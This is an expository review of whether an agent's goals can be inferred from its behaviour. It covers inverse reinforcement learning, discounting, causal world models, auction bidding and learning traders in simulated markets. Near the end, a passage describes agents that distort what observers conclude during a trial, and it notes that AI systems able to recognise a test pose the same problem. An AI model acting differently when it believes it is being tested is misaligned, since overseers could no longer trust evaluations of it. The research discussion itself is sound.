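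The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

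Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of planning with these preferences. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and doesn't buy it. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so an observer has to know which kind of planner the person is as well as how they discount.

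For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners, Skalse and Abate show that a form of potential shaping again describes all the rewards that fit the behaviour, at least in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. But these rewards often don't determine what an exponential discounter with the same goals should do. In almost any such task, for any true reward, another reward produces the same hyperbolic behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting. With k = 1, the only possible exception is a discount factor of 0.5, which gives a reward one step away the same weight as hyperbolic discounting does. Even with that factor, the behaviour doesn't determine the best policies in some tasks. Someone trying to help a person plan consistently therefore often can't tell from the person's choices which plan would best serve their goals.

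An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting may also misread the behaviour. If a naive person buys a gym membership because they want to exercise, but then goes home instead, the observer must conclude that they value having the membership for its own sake, since an optimal planner with exponential discounting would have no other reason to buy it.

### What the set can still tell an observer

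Defenders of this approach reply that a large set of possible rewards can still be useful, as long as the observer believes the assumptions behind it. Skalse and colleagues point out that researchers often keep adding assumptions until only one reward remains. They prefer to follow the economists Charles Manski and Elie Tamer in describing which rewards remain possible under each set of assumptions. Observers can then check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for their purpose.

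This works well for some questions. If the observer knows only that the discount factor lies between 0.8 and 0.95, the person who was indifferent about paying 9 now must expect a benefit between about 9.5 and 11.3. This range reflects the observer's knowledge more accurately than a single estimate of 10, and it is narrow enough to be useful. In the example of the student, every reward function in the set makes finishing better than dropping out by 10, whatever the potentials.

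The set is less informative about how good a situation is for the agent. If the student starts out enrolled and finishes, the outcome is worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. If she starts outside, enrols and finishes, it is worth 9 under both. She is therefore better off starting on the course under the first function, and worse off under the second. Her choices can't show which is true, because she never chooses where to start.

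The reply also depends on the true planner being among those the observer considers, and the agent's behaviour may give no warning if it isn't. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits a Boltzmann-rational planner with some reward function, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent plans this way. An observer can guard against this by including more planners, but this enlarges the set of possible rewards. If someone buys a gym membership and doesn't go, the set would include both a wish to exercise and a liking for owning a membership, and the observer would not know whether the person would welcome a reminder to exercise.

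## The view that only predictions matter, and how far behaviour supports them

Someone might reply that a goal is a tool for predicting behaviour. On this view, an agent has whichever goal best predicts what it does, and nobody needs to choose between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Whether a person bought a gym membership to exercise or to own one matters only if it affects what the person does next.

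The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates it with a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps an observer guess how bears will act as the climate changes, even if the observer knows nothing about how a bear's brain works.

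### The case for the view

Inferred goals often predict behaviour well. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred Pittsburgh taxi drivers' preferences from some of their routes and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the others. Inferred goals can also help where there is no precedent in past behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax by much, so its records contain little direct evidence of what a large cut would do. Economists instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate a lower tax.

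A defender of the intentional stance can also answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Their compatible pairs of planner and reward all give the same predictions about the man with the biscuits in every situation, so the defender can say that the pairs describe the same man in different ways, just as 0°C and 32°F describe the same temperature.

But real observers see an agent in only some situations. Two explanations can fit the agent's behaviour equally well in all of those and still make different predictions about others. For example, the agents that both picked A 88% of the time behaved differently once an experimenter added a bonus to B. The intentional stance gives no reason to prefer one explanation before the new situation arises, so its usefulness depends on how much the observed behaviour reveals about unobserved situations.

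### An agent with known goals and unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind study an agent that takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They represent this model as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of other variables and unobserved factors. To predict what would happen if someone fixed a variable, the agent replaces that variable's equation with the fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the agent behaves as if it contained these equations.

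They assume that the observer knows a great deal. The observer can see the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1 such as whether a patient recovers, and has data on the results of every available decision. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, which means that it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in the environment where the observer watched it:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

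Here V stands for all the observed variables, P_d is their true distribution after decision d, and P̂_d is the distribution the agent expects.

The environment then changes. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it isn't the best under any world model that fits the data. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When the agent has only two options, the terms mean the same thing.

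### Two world models and opposite treatments

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. Two of the types have blood pressure at a certain level, the target level. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to the target level.

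In the table, 1 means a patient recovers and 0 means the patient doesn't. Each pair of numbers gives the result of treatment A, then treatment B.

| Patient type | At target level without the drug | Without the drug (both world models) | With the drug, world model 1 | With the drug, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | No | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
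| 4 | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Without the drug, B works better and the system chooses it. Both world models fit all the data from that period. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. Their predictions differ for the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen those patients at the target level. With the drug, a system that has world model 1 will choose B and one that has world model 2 will choose A.

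The observer knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover, so this uncertainty comes entirely from the system's beliefs about causes. Blood pressure might itself change how well a treatment works, or it might only be a sign of other differences between patients, and the data fit both possibilities.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the system's preference could go in each direction. Take the share of patients that the system expects to recover with B, and subtract the share it expects to recover with A. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 to the share for B and 0.2 to the share for A. The system could believe anything about the remaining 0.6. If it believes that all of those patients would recover with A and none with B, the difference is

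0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4,

which is what world model 2 implies. If it believes the reverse, the difference is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this second limit from A's side, as an advantage for A of at least −0.8. B's advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, so the system's record has narrowed the range, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

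### The general condition

Their first theorem extends this calculation to any number of decisions and to agents that see some context c before deciding, such as a patient's age. Suppose someone fixes the variables Z at the value z. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, d and d*, for which

L(d) − U(d*) > 0,

where

L(d) = m_d p_d / (p_d + q_d)

U(d*) = (m_d* p_d* + q_d*) / (p_d* + q_d*).

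L(d) is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from d, and U(d*) is the highest that it could expect from d*. The observer can rule out a decision only if the highest utility that the agent could expect from it is below the lowest that the agent could expect from some alternative. p_d is the share of cases after decision d in which the context was c and Z happened to equal z, and m_d is the average utility in those cases. q_d is the share in which Z had some other value, and the observer cannot determine the agent's beliefs from these cases. If there is no context, both denominators equal 1 and the formula reduces to the calculation for the two treatments.

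This condition is hard to meet. Suppose there is no context and Z equals z equally often after either decision, so that p and q are the same for both. The cases where Z equalled z can favour one decision by at most p, while the agent's unknown beliefs about the other cases can favour the alternative by up to q. The observer therefore can't rule out either decision unless Z already equalled z more than half the time. In the medical example, Z equalled z for only 40% of patients, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the system predictable.

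The observer can predict less when the system knows less about what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, no amount of data from the old environment can rule out any decision. The observer can also predict less if the system's goal is uncertain. Suppose the system has its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as healthy. B's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to recovery, the range returns to −1 to 1.

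These limits are worst cases over every world model that fits, including some that few people would find plausible. In world model 2, for instance, the drug makes types 2 and 5 recover with A when they otherwise wouldn't. An observer who knows more about the causes can narrow the limits. Suppose the observer is sure that the system treats blood pressure as the only relevant difference between patients at the target level and the rest. The system would then expect everyone on the drug to respond as types 1 and 4 do, with 100% recovering on B and 50% on A, so it would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker assumptions about causes also narrow the range. But the observer can't get these assumptions from the system's past choices.

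### Rewards in a changed environment

IRL researchers usually face the opposite problem, since they assume that the agent's beliefs are correct and try to infer its reward. Their predictions can also fail in a new environment. The student described earlier either wants a qualification or enjoys enrolling and dreads dropping out, and enrolling and finishing is worth 9 to her either way. If the college charges a fee that lowers her reward by 5 units, the plan is worth 4 in both cases and she still enrols.

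Now suppose the college starts cancelling half its courses before the first class, without refunds. If she wants the qualification, enrolling is worth 0.5 × 9 − 5 = −0.5, so she does not enrol. If she enjoys enrolling itself, she gets the 9 as soon as she enrols, so enrolling is still worth 9 − 5 = 4 and she still enrols. An observer who had watched her only under the old rules could not have known whether she would enrol now.

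Skalse and Abate prove a worst-case result for an observer who knows which of the three standard planners the agent uses. Suppose the probabilities that connect actions to outcomes change, even slightly and in a single state. Then, whatever the agent's behaviour was, some pairs of reward functions that fit it come arbitrarily close to ranking all policies in opposite orders in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. As with a misjudged discount factor, a tiny change has this effect only when the rewards are extreme. The student's rewards are much more ordinary, but the change in her environment is large.

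An experiment that Rawat and Rust describe shows the practical difference. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk by imitating an expert. One existing method, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. The resulting reward depends on how the expert moves with four working legs, and the ant failed completely when two of them stopped working. Fu and colleagues' method divides what the network learns into a reward and a potential-shaping term, then keeps only the reward. With this reward, the ant learned to crawl on its remaining legs. However, they could guarantee that the method finds the true reward only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state.

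### Predictions that survive

Ambiguity in a reward function is harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the identified set gives the same answer. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to compare data sources with the tasks people want to use them for. Economists apply the same test to counterfactuals, which are predictions of what people or firms would do if conditions changed. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) call a counterfactual identified if all payoffs that fit the data predict the same response.

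They illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost when it joins and a fixed cost in each later period that it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. The economist can measure the firm's other profits but can't work out these three numbers from its choices, so has to assume a value for one of them, usually zero.

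| | True value | Estimate if scrap value is set to 0 | Estimate if fixed cost is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

The three columns differ only by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.95, so they all fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. For example, setting the fixed cost to 0 raises the estimated scrap value by 110 and the estimated entry cost by 0.95 × 110 = 104.5.

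Suppose the government pays 0.9 to any firm that enters. When demand is low, the chance that an inactive firm enters rises from 73% to 80%, and all three columns predict this. Now suppose the government instead covers 10% of the entry cost. Since the true cost is 9, the subsidy and its effect are the same. But an economist who had set the scrap value to zero would think that entering earns the firm 0.5, treat the subsidy as a small tax, and predict that the chance of entry would fall to 72.5%. An economist who had set the fixed cost to zero would think the subsidy was worth 11.35 and predict that 99.8% of inactive firms would enter.

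An economist can infer from the firm's choices how much more valuable it is, in the long run, to be always active than always inactive. The economist can then calculate how a payment of a known size would change that difference, but not how a payment set as a percentage of the entry cost would, because the entry cost is unknown.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same contrast in data on American farmland. They estimated farmers' payoffs in two ways. One assumed that leaving land without crops has no costs or benefits beyond the returns they could measure. The other replaced this assumption with data on the resale price of land, and it implied that switching a field out of crops costs about $2,400 an acre on average. Both estimates predicted that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by the same amount, between 5% and 6%. But when the cost of replanting rose, in a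 scenario designed to resemble a tax on fertiliser, the estimate based on land prices predicted less cropland and the other predicted more, because it left out the benefit of resting a field for a year.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also work out which kinds of prediction are safe. If only payoffs change, the observer can always predict the response to adding known amounts to particular payoffs (as with the student's fee), multiplying every payoff by the same number, or adding the same amount to every payoff. Whether the observer can predict the response to any other change in payoffs depends on how actions affect future states, which the observer has to check in the data. The observer can also predict what happens when an option disappears, provided the remaining options lead to the same outcomes as before.

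Changes in how actions lead to outcomes, such as the cancelled courses, are usually unsafe, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues found an exception. When they made all three levels of demand equally likely in every period, the predicted probability that an inactive firm would enter was 87% in every column of the table. The ambiguity in the three unknown numbers doesn't affect this prediction because the firm can't influence demand, the economist has already measured the firm's profits at each level of demand, and the unknown numbers don't depend on demand.

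It is possible to predict safely what someone will do without knowing how much better or worse off they will be. If every reward in the student's original problem doubled, her choices would stay the same. But a doubling after she had enrolled would be worth 10 to her if she wants the qualification and nothing if she enjoys enrolling. Someone who only wants to forecast enrolment can follow the intentional stance and ignore this difference, but a college would need to know her motive to tell whether the change helped her.

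When the data allow several answers, the observer may still be able to give a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues find in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that few counterfactuals about decisions over time have a single answer. For the others, they calculate upper and lower limits on quantities such as average welfare. Adding mild assumptions about payoffs narrows the range.

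## Whether watching the agent in other environments removes the ambiguity

The cancelled courses make it harder to predict whether the student will enrol, but her response helps reveal why she enrols. An observer can therefore learn about an agent's motives by watching how it acts when its environment changes.

Theorists who assume a particular planner have proved that observing an agent in a few well-chosen environments can remove almost all the ambiguity in its reward function. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no number of environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner.

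### Designing the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an optimal agent that gets a reward for each state it arrives in, and an observer who can decide where every action leads. Amin and Singh call ambiguity *representational* if the competing reward functions produce the same behaviour in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes the agent's behaviour, so they regard the choice between such functions as a choice of units. They call ambiguity *experimental* if the functions fit the behaviour seen so far but would produce different behaviour in some other environment. An observer with complete control over where actions lead can eliminate experimental ambiguity.

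The observer begins by finding the agent's favourite state. Two states are connected so that the agent can stay where it is or move to the other, and its choice reveals which it prefers. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. In each remaining state s, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α, the observer finds the point where the agent is indifferent:

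R(s) = α R_min + (1 − α) R_max.

With 1,000 states, it takes about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten more to narrow every α to a range of 0.001. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. An agent indifferent to everything could have made the same choices, so Amin and Singh exclude that case.

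They accept that nobody can rearrange an agent's world this freely, so they also study an observer who can only add walls to a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on the way. Suppose new walls then put x 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent goes to y and stays there, y must be rewarding. Because y is 7 steps closer, with a discount factor of 0.8 its reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

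Amin and Singh's algorithm picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, however the agent responds. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, even the best of the many versions they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

### When two environments are enough

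A noisy agent's choices reveal how much better one option is than another, whereas an optimal agent's choices reveal only which is better. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore needs only two environments to remove the ambiguity for a maximum-causal-entropy planner with a known entropy weight. The reward function must be the same in both environments, but the transition probabilities or the discount factors must differ.

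In one environment, the observer can't detect potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′) | s, a], for every state s and action a,

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Each side is a change to the reward that its own environment would hide, so the condition means that the only change hidden by both is the addition of a constant. If the pair meets this condition and some reward function fits both policies, the observer can recover that function up to a constant.

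In the student's case, giving the enrolled state a potential of Φ under the old rules changes the reward for enrolling by 0.9Φ and the rewards for finishing and dropping out by −Φ. If the college cancels half its courses, a potential of Φ̃ changes these rewards by 0.45Φ̃ and −Φ̃ respectively. With all other potentials at zero, the two sets of changes match only if Φ and Φ̃ are both zero, so any shaping can be detected by watching the student in both environments.

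This condition is awkward to check in larger problems. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent calculation. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments and I is the identity matrix. They then stack the results for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

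rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The 2|S| columns stand for the unknown long-run values of the states in the two environments. A rank of 2|S| − 1 means that the policies determine all of these values except for one overall constant. With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

If only the discount factor differs, the observer can instead subtract the transition matrix of each remaining action from that of the first action and stack the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1, which requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead.

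These conditions are often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them met the conditions. A grid of 100 squares also met them when the agent's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. But meeting the conditions may not be enough in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward, a form of weak identification.

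In financial markets, watching the agent in other environments usually doesn't remove the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough if part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, and they give stock market fluctuations as an example. A small investor may enjoy seeing the market rise, but she can't make it rise, so this enjoyment never affects her choices.

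The missing information may not matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can predict behaviour in a new environment if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In their example, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Watching the firm under two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, but this was enough to predict its investment when volatility was far higher. They could also recover the exact reward by assuming that it was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment.

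### What has to stay the same

These results assume that the reward depends on the state and the action, but not on what happens next. Suppose the student enjoys having a place on a course, rather than the act of enrolling, so she gets the reward of 9 only if the course goes ahead. With half the courses cancelled and a fee of 5, enrolling is worth 0.5 × 9 − 5 = −0.5, the same as for a student who wants the qualification. The two students would also make the same choices at any other cancellation rate, because their rewards differ by potential shaping whether or not the course goes ahead.

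A change in patience would still distinguish the students. With a discount factor of 0.5, enrolling and finishing is worth 5 to the student who wants the qualification and 9 to the student who enjoys having a place, so only the second would pay a fee of 7. But an observer can't easily make someone less patient. The observer could instead compare people who have the same rewards but different discount factors, but would need to know those factors.

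*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the observer doesn't know the agents' discount factors. In a small test problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that fitted both agents perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions worked badly on new tasks. With the full set of agents in each test problem, only the true discount factors fitted.

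Additional environments can expose a wrong assumption as well as narrow the set of possible rewards. In a single environment, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits a noisy planner with some reward. With two environments, 18 states and five actions, the observer has 90 equations for 36 unknown values, so most pairs of policies won't fit any reward. If no reward fits, at least one assumption is wrong, but the observer can't tell whether it is the assumed planner, the discount factor or the belief that the reward stayed the same.

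### An auction with a third bidder

Economists have used the same idea to measure attitudes to risk in auctions. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who values the object at v and wins with a bid of b gains v − b. Suppose the utility of this gain is (v − b)^ρ, where the incentive parameter ρ is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and lower for a risk-averse one. The observer sees the bids but not the values.

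Suppose there are two bidders, and their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A bid of b beats the other bidder with probability 2b, so a bidder chooses b to maximise

2b (v − b)^ρ.

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives 1/b = ρ/(v − b), and therefore

b = v / (1 + ρ).

If ρ is 1, people bid half of what the object is worth to them, so their values must be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, they bid two-thirds, because they will give up some of the gain for a better chance of winning. Their values must then be spread evenly between 0 and 0.75. Both explanations fit the bids perfectly, as does any other ρ between 0 and 1 if the highest value is (1 + ρ)/2. Recording more auctions with two bidders therefore wouldn't identify ρ.

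Now a third bidder joins. Each bidder has to beat two others, so the probability of winning is the square of the probability of beating one. The same calculation gives b = 2v / (2 + ρ).

| | Indifferent to risk (ρ = 1) | Averse to risk (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 1 | 0.75 |
| Highest bid with two bidders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest bid with three bidders | 0.667 | 0.6 |

The extra competition raises risk-averse bidders' bids by less, because they were already bidding close to their values. If the highest bid with three bidders is t, the observer can calculate ρ = (2t − 1)/(1 − t), which is 1 for a bid of two-thirds and 0.5 for a bid of 0.6.

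*Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First‐Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2009) proves a more general result without assuming a particular formula for utility. Bids alone don't identify the bidders' utility function, but bids from auctions with different numbers of bidders do, provided the distribution of values doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

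This condition is essential. If more valuable objects attract a third bidder, a highest bid of 0.667 could come from risk-averse bidders with ρ = 0.5 whose highest value had risen from 0.75 to 0.833. An observer who assumed that values had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that the bidders were indifferent to risk.

Other economists use different sources of variation. In *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders*, Campo, Guerre and colleagues (2011) compare auctions of different objects, which requires additional assumptions about the form of the utility function and the distribution of values. In an earlier version, they applied their method to US Forest Service timber sales and tested whether the bidders were indifferent to risk. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* (2016) deals with objects that differ in ways the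 bidders can see but the economist can't. These differences tend to raise or lower all the bids in an auction together, and the method uses this pattern to separate differences between objects from differences between bidders.

A change in an exchange's rules could serve the same purpose as the third bidder, but it may also change who trades. The fee change on the Johannesburg exchange, for instance, gave new fast traders a reason to enter. Even with a record of every order, an observer would have to separate how existing traders responded from the effect of new traders with different incentives.

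### Probing an opponent

Sometimes the observer is part of the agent's environment and can change it by acting differently. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds using the softmax rule. The leader wants to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy.

They prove that watching responses to a single policy can leave an agent's incentives ambiguous even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a game much like this one. A café owner tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to play jazz or rock, and a customer decides whether to come in without knowing which is playing. Compared with staying out, a jazz lover gains 0.5 by coming in when the café plays jazz and loses 0.5 when it plays rock. For a rock lover, the numbers are reversed. With the coin toss, coming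 in has an average advantage of zero for both, so each comes half the time, and the owner could watch for years without learning which kind of customer this is. If the owner announces that the café will play only jazz, and the customer's choice precision is 2, a jazz lover will come 73% of the time and a rock lover 27%.

Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for such informative policies. In each round, it chooses the policy whose response should reveal most about the uncertain parts of the follower's reward, then updates its estimate from the response. After K responses, the leader's loss from not knowing the true reward is at most proportional to K^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many responses. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in the hardest games.

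The guarantee applies to the leader's loss, not to the error in the inferred reward. If the same policy is best under two rewards, the leader may remain unable to tell them apart, but this doesn't increase its loss. The leader must also know the follower's precision and which features of the game the reward depends on. In theory, the leader may need a very long initial phase of exploration, although this phase made little difference in practice.

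Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol routes, and a poacher chose among 23 locations. Over 50 runs with up to 1,600 poacher decisions each, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative. One alternative, based on the poacher's responses to a patrol that was already optimal, did almost as well for the rangers' original goal. Probing had a clearer advantage when the rangers used the inferred reward for ten other goals with different priority areas. The simulated poacher followed the softmax rule exactly, so the test does not show how well the method would work on real poachers.

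### What other environments cannot reveal

All these methods assume a planner. Without that assumption, no experiment can rule out the sign-reversed pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because their proof already covers every situation a new environment could create. A bidder who wants to lose money but always picks the worst bid for that goal will bid like someone who wants to make money, however many other bidders take part.

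A more plausible example is a bidder who is indifferent to risk but pessimistic, and treats a probability p of winning as if it were p². This bidder maximises p²(v − b). A risk-averse bidder with ρ = 0.5 maximises p(v − b)^0.5. The first expression is the square of the second, so both are largest at the same bid. The two bidders will therefore behave identically in every first-price auction, and the estimate of ρ from the third bidder will be 0.5 for both.

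A different experiment, using a gamble that pays 100 or 36 with equal probability, can tell these two apart. The risk-averse bidder gets an average utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 from the gamble, the same as from 64 for certain. The pessimist gives the better prize a weight of 0.25 and values the gamble at 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 36 = 52. If someone offers each of them 58 instead, only the pessimist will accept. New environments can therefore rule out particular planners that the observer has thought of. But whichever planner and reward still fit the behaviour, their sign-reversed version will fit it too, and the observer has to reject that version on other grounds.

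An agent that knows about the experiment may also act to influence what the observer concludes. Bergerault and colleagues' follower responds to each policy as if the game ended that day, but a real poacher might look further ahead. Suppose one area is worth 10 more per day than any other, and the rangers leave it unguarded for a 20-day trial to see whether it attracts poachers. The poacher gives up 200 by staying away, but gains 1,000 if the rangers then wrongly conclude that nobody wants to poach there and leave it unguarded for another 100 days. Similarly, bidders who expect a seller to use their bids to set a minimum price for the next auction have a reason to bid less. AI systems that can recognise a test raise the same problem.

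The observer could include these later consequences in the model of the environment. The poacher's absence would then be consistent with either a strong interest in the area or a lack of interest. To tell which, the rangers would need to know whether the poacher was aware of the trial and how the poacher expected them to use the results. They can't infer either from the poacher's absence.

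## Whether the ambiguity persists when simulated traders learn

The traders in Platt and Gebbie's simulated markets followed scripts, so calibration could at best have revealed their behaviour, not their incentives. A modeller can instead give each trader a reward and train it by reinforcement learning. The modeller then knows both the reward and the planner (the learning algorithm), and training produces the behaviour. For example, a trader that loses reward for holding stock should learn to sell it sooner.

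Learning ties traders' behaviour to their incentives when the modeller starts with the rewards and simulates the market. Calibration instead infers the rewards from market data, and traders with different rewards may still learn to produce the same data.

### Calibrating what merchants want

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, simulated a market in which five or ten merchants trade a good such as coffee with 500 customers. A merchant sets its buying and selling prices, and can also get rid of stock at a public reference price. Its reward in each period is

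profit − ξ × |stock|,

where the incentive parameter ξ sets how much the merchant dislikes holding stock.

Someone who watched a well-trained merchant closely could estimate ξ. Suppose selling a unit at the reference price brings in 0.5 less than waiting for a customer, and the merchant sells at that price only when the expected wait exceeds five periods. Holding the unit for five periods must then cost about 0.5, so ξ is about 0.1.

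Vadori and colleagues calibrated their model to much less information. All the merchants share one neural network, which receives each merchant's type as an input. The type consists of ξ and the fraction of customers the merchant can reach in each of ten groups. One set of parameters governs the first merchant's type, and another governs all its rivals' types. Two of the five experiments had 23 parameters to calibrate, of which 20 described access to customers and only three described ξ.

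A second learner adjusts these parameters while the merchants train. It moves more slowly than they learn, which gives them time to adapt and avoids retraining them from scratch after every change. In one experiment, the first merchant was supposed to handle 40% of the customers' trade and all the merchants together 80%. The second learner's reward was

1 / (1 + |0.4 − first merchant's share| + |0.8 − combined share|).

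This equals 1 whenever the market meets both targets, so it gives the second learner no basis for choosing among the ways of meeting them. Two numbers can't generally determine 23 parameters. For example, the first merchant could get its 40% by reaching half the customers and winning 80% of their trade, or by reaching 80% of them and winning half.

Vadori and colleagues measured how closely the market met its targets, whether the merchants' rewards settled and how smoothly the parameters changed. Their method did better on these measures than Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, but they did not test whether other settings would have fitted equally well. Other experiments had up to 20 targets, but most of these were for transaction sizes. Customers in the fifth group always trade five units, those in the sixth always trade six, and so on. Transaction sizes are therefore probably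 better evidence of which customers a merchant reaches than of ξ.

Incomplete learning can also distort the result. In one experiment with Bayesian optimisation, the first merchant's reward settled below zero, although it could have earned zero by doing nothing. Vadori and colleagues attribute this to large jumps in the parameters, which left the merchants too little time to adapt. The value of ξ at that point would not explain the merchant's behaviour, because the merchant had not yet learned to act on it.

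A market also makes each trader's behaviour depend on what the others want. In a follow-up, *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) simulate currency dealers who care about both profit and market share. They point out that making a dealer's competitors more averse to risk could increase that dealer's share, so a large share might mean that the dealer wants market share or that its rivals are cautious. The same incentives might also lead to different behaviour, because the 2020 paper proves that the merchants' learning can reach an equilibrium under certain conditions, but not that there is only one.

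### One learning seller

In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, Dicks and Gebbie (2022) added a single learning trader to a scripted market. They adapted the matching-engine model from Gebbie's group and calibrated it to a day of trading in Naspers shares. The learner had to sell 21,500, 43,000 or 86,000 shares, about 3%, 6% or 12% of the simulated day's volume, and its reward was the money it received. It started from a schedule of 430 equal orders and could change the size of each, from zero to twice the scheduled amount.

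The learner based its decisions on the time left, the shares left, the spread and the volume waiting at the best bid. One version divided each of these into five levels, giving 625 possible situations, and another used ten levels, giving 10,000.

Some of the learners weakened the tendency of purchases to follow purchases and sales to follow sales, but adding the learner left most of the price statistics roughly unchanged. The exception was the Hurst exponent, which fell when the learner had one of the two larger orders to sell, so price movements reversed more often. The exponent also fell when Dicks and Gebbie increased the number of scripted traders who bet on a return to underlying value (correlation −0.70). Someone who saw only a lower exponent could not tell whether it came from a large seller or from more of these traders.

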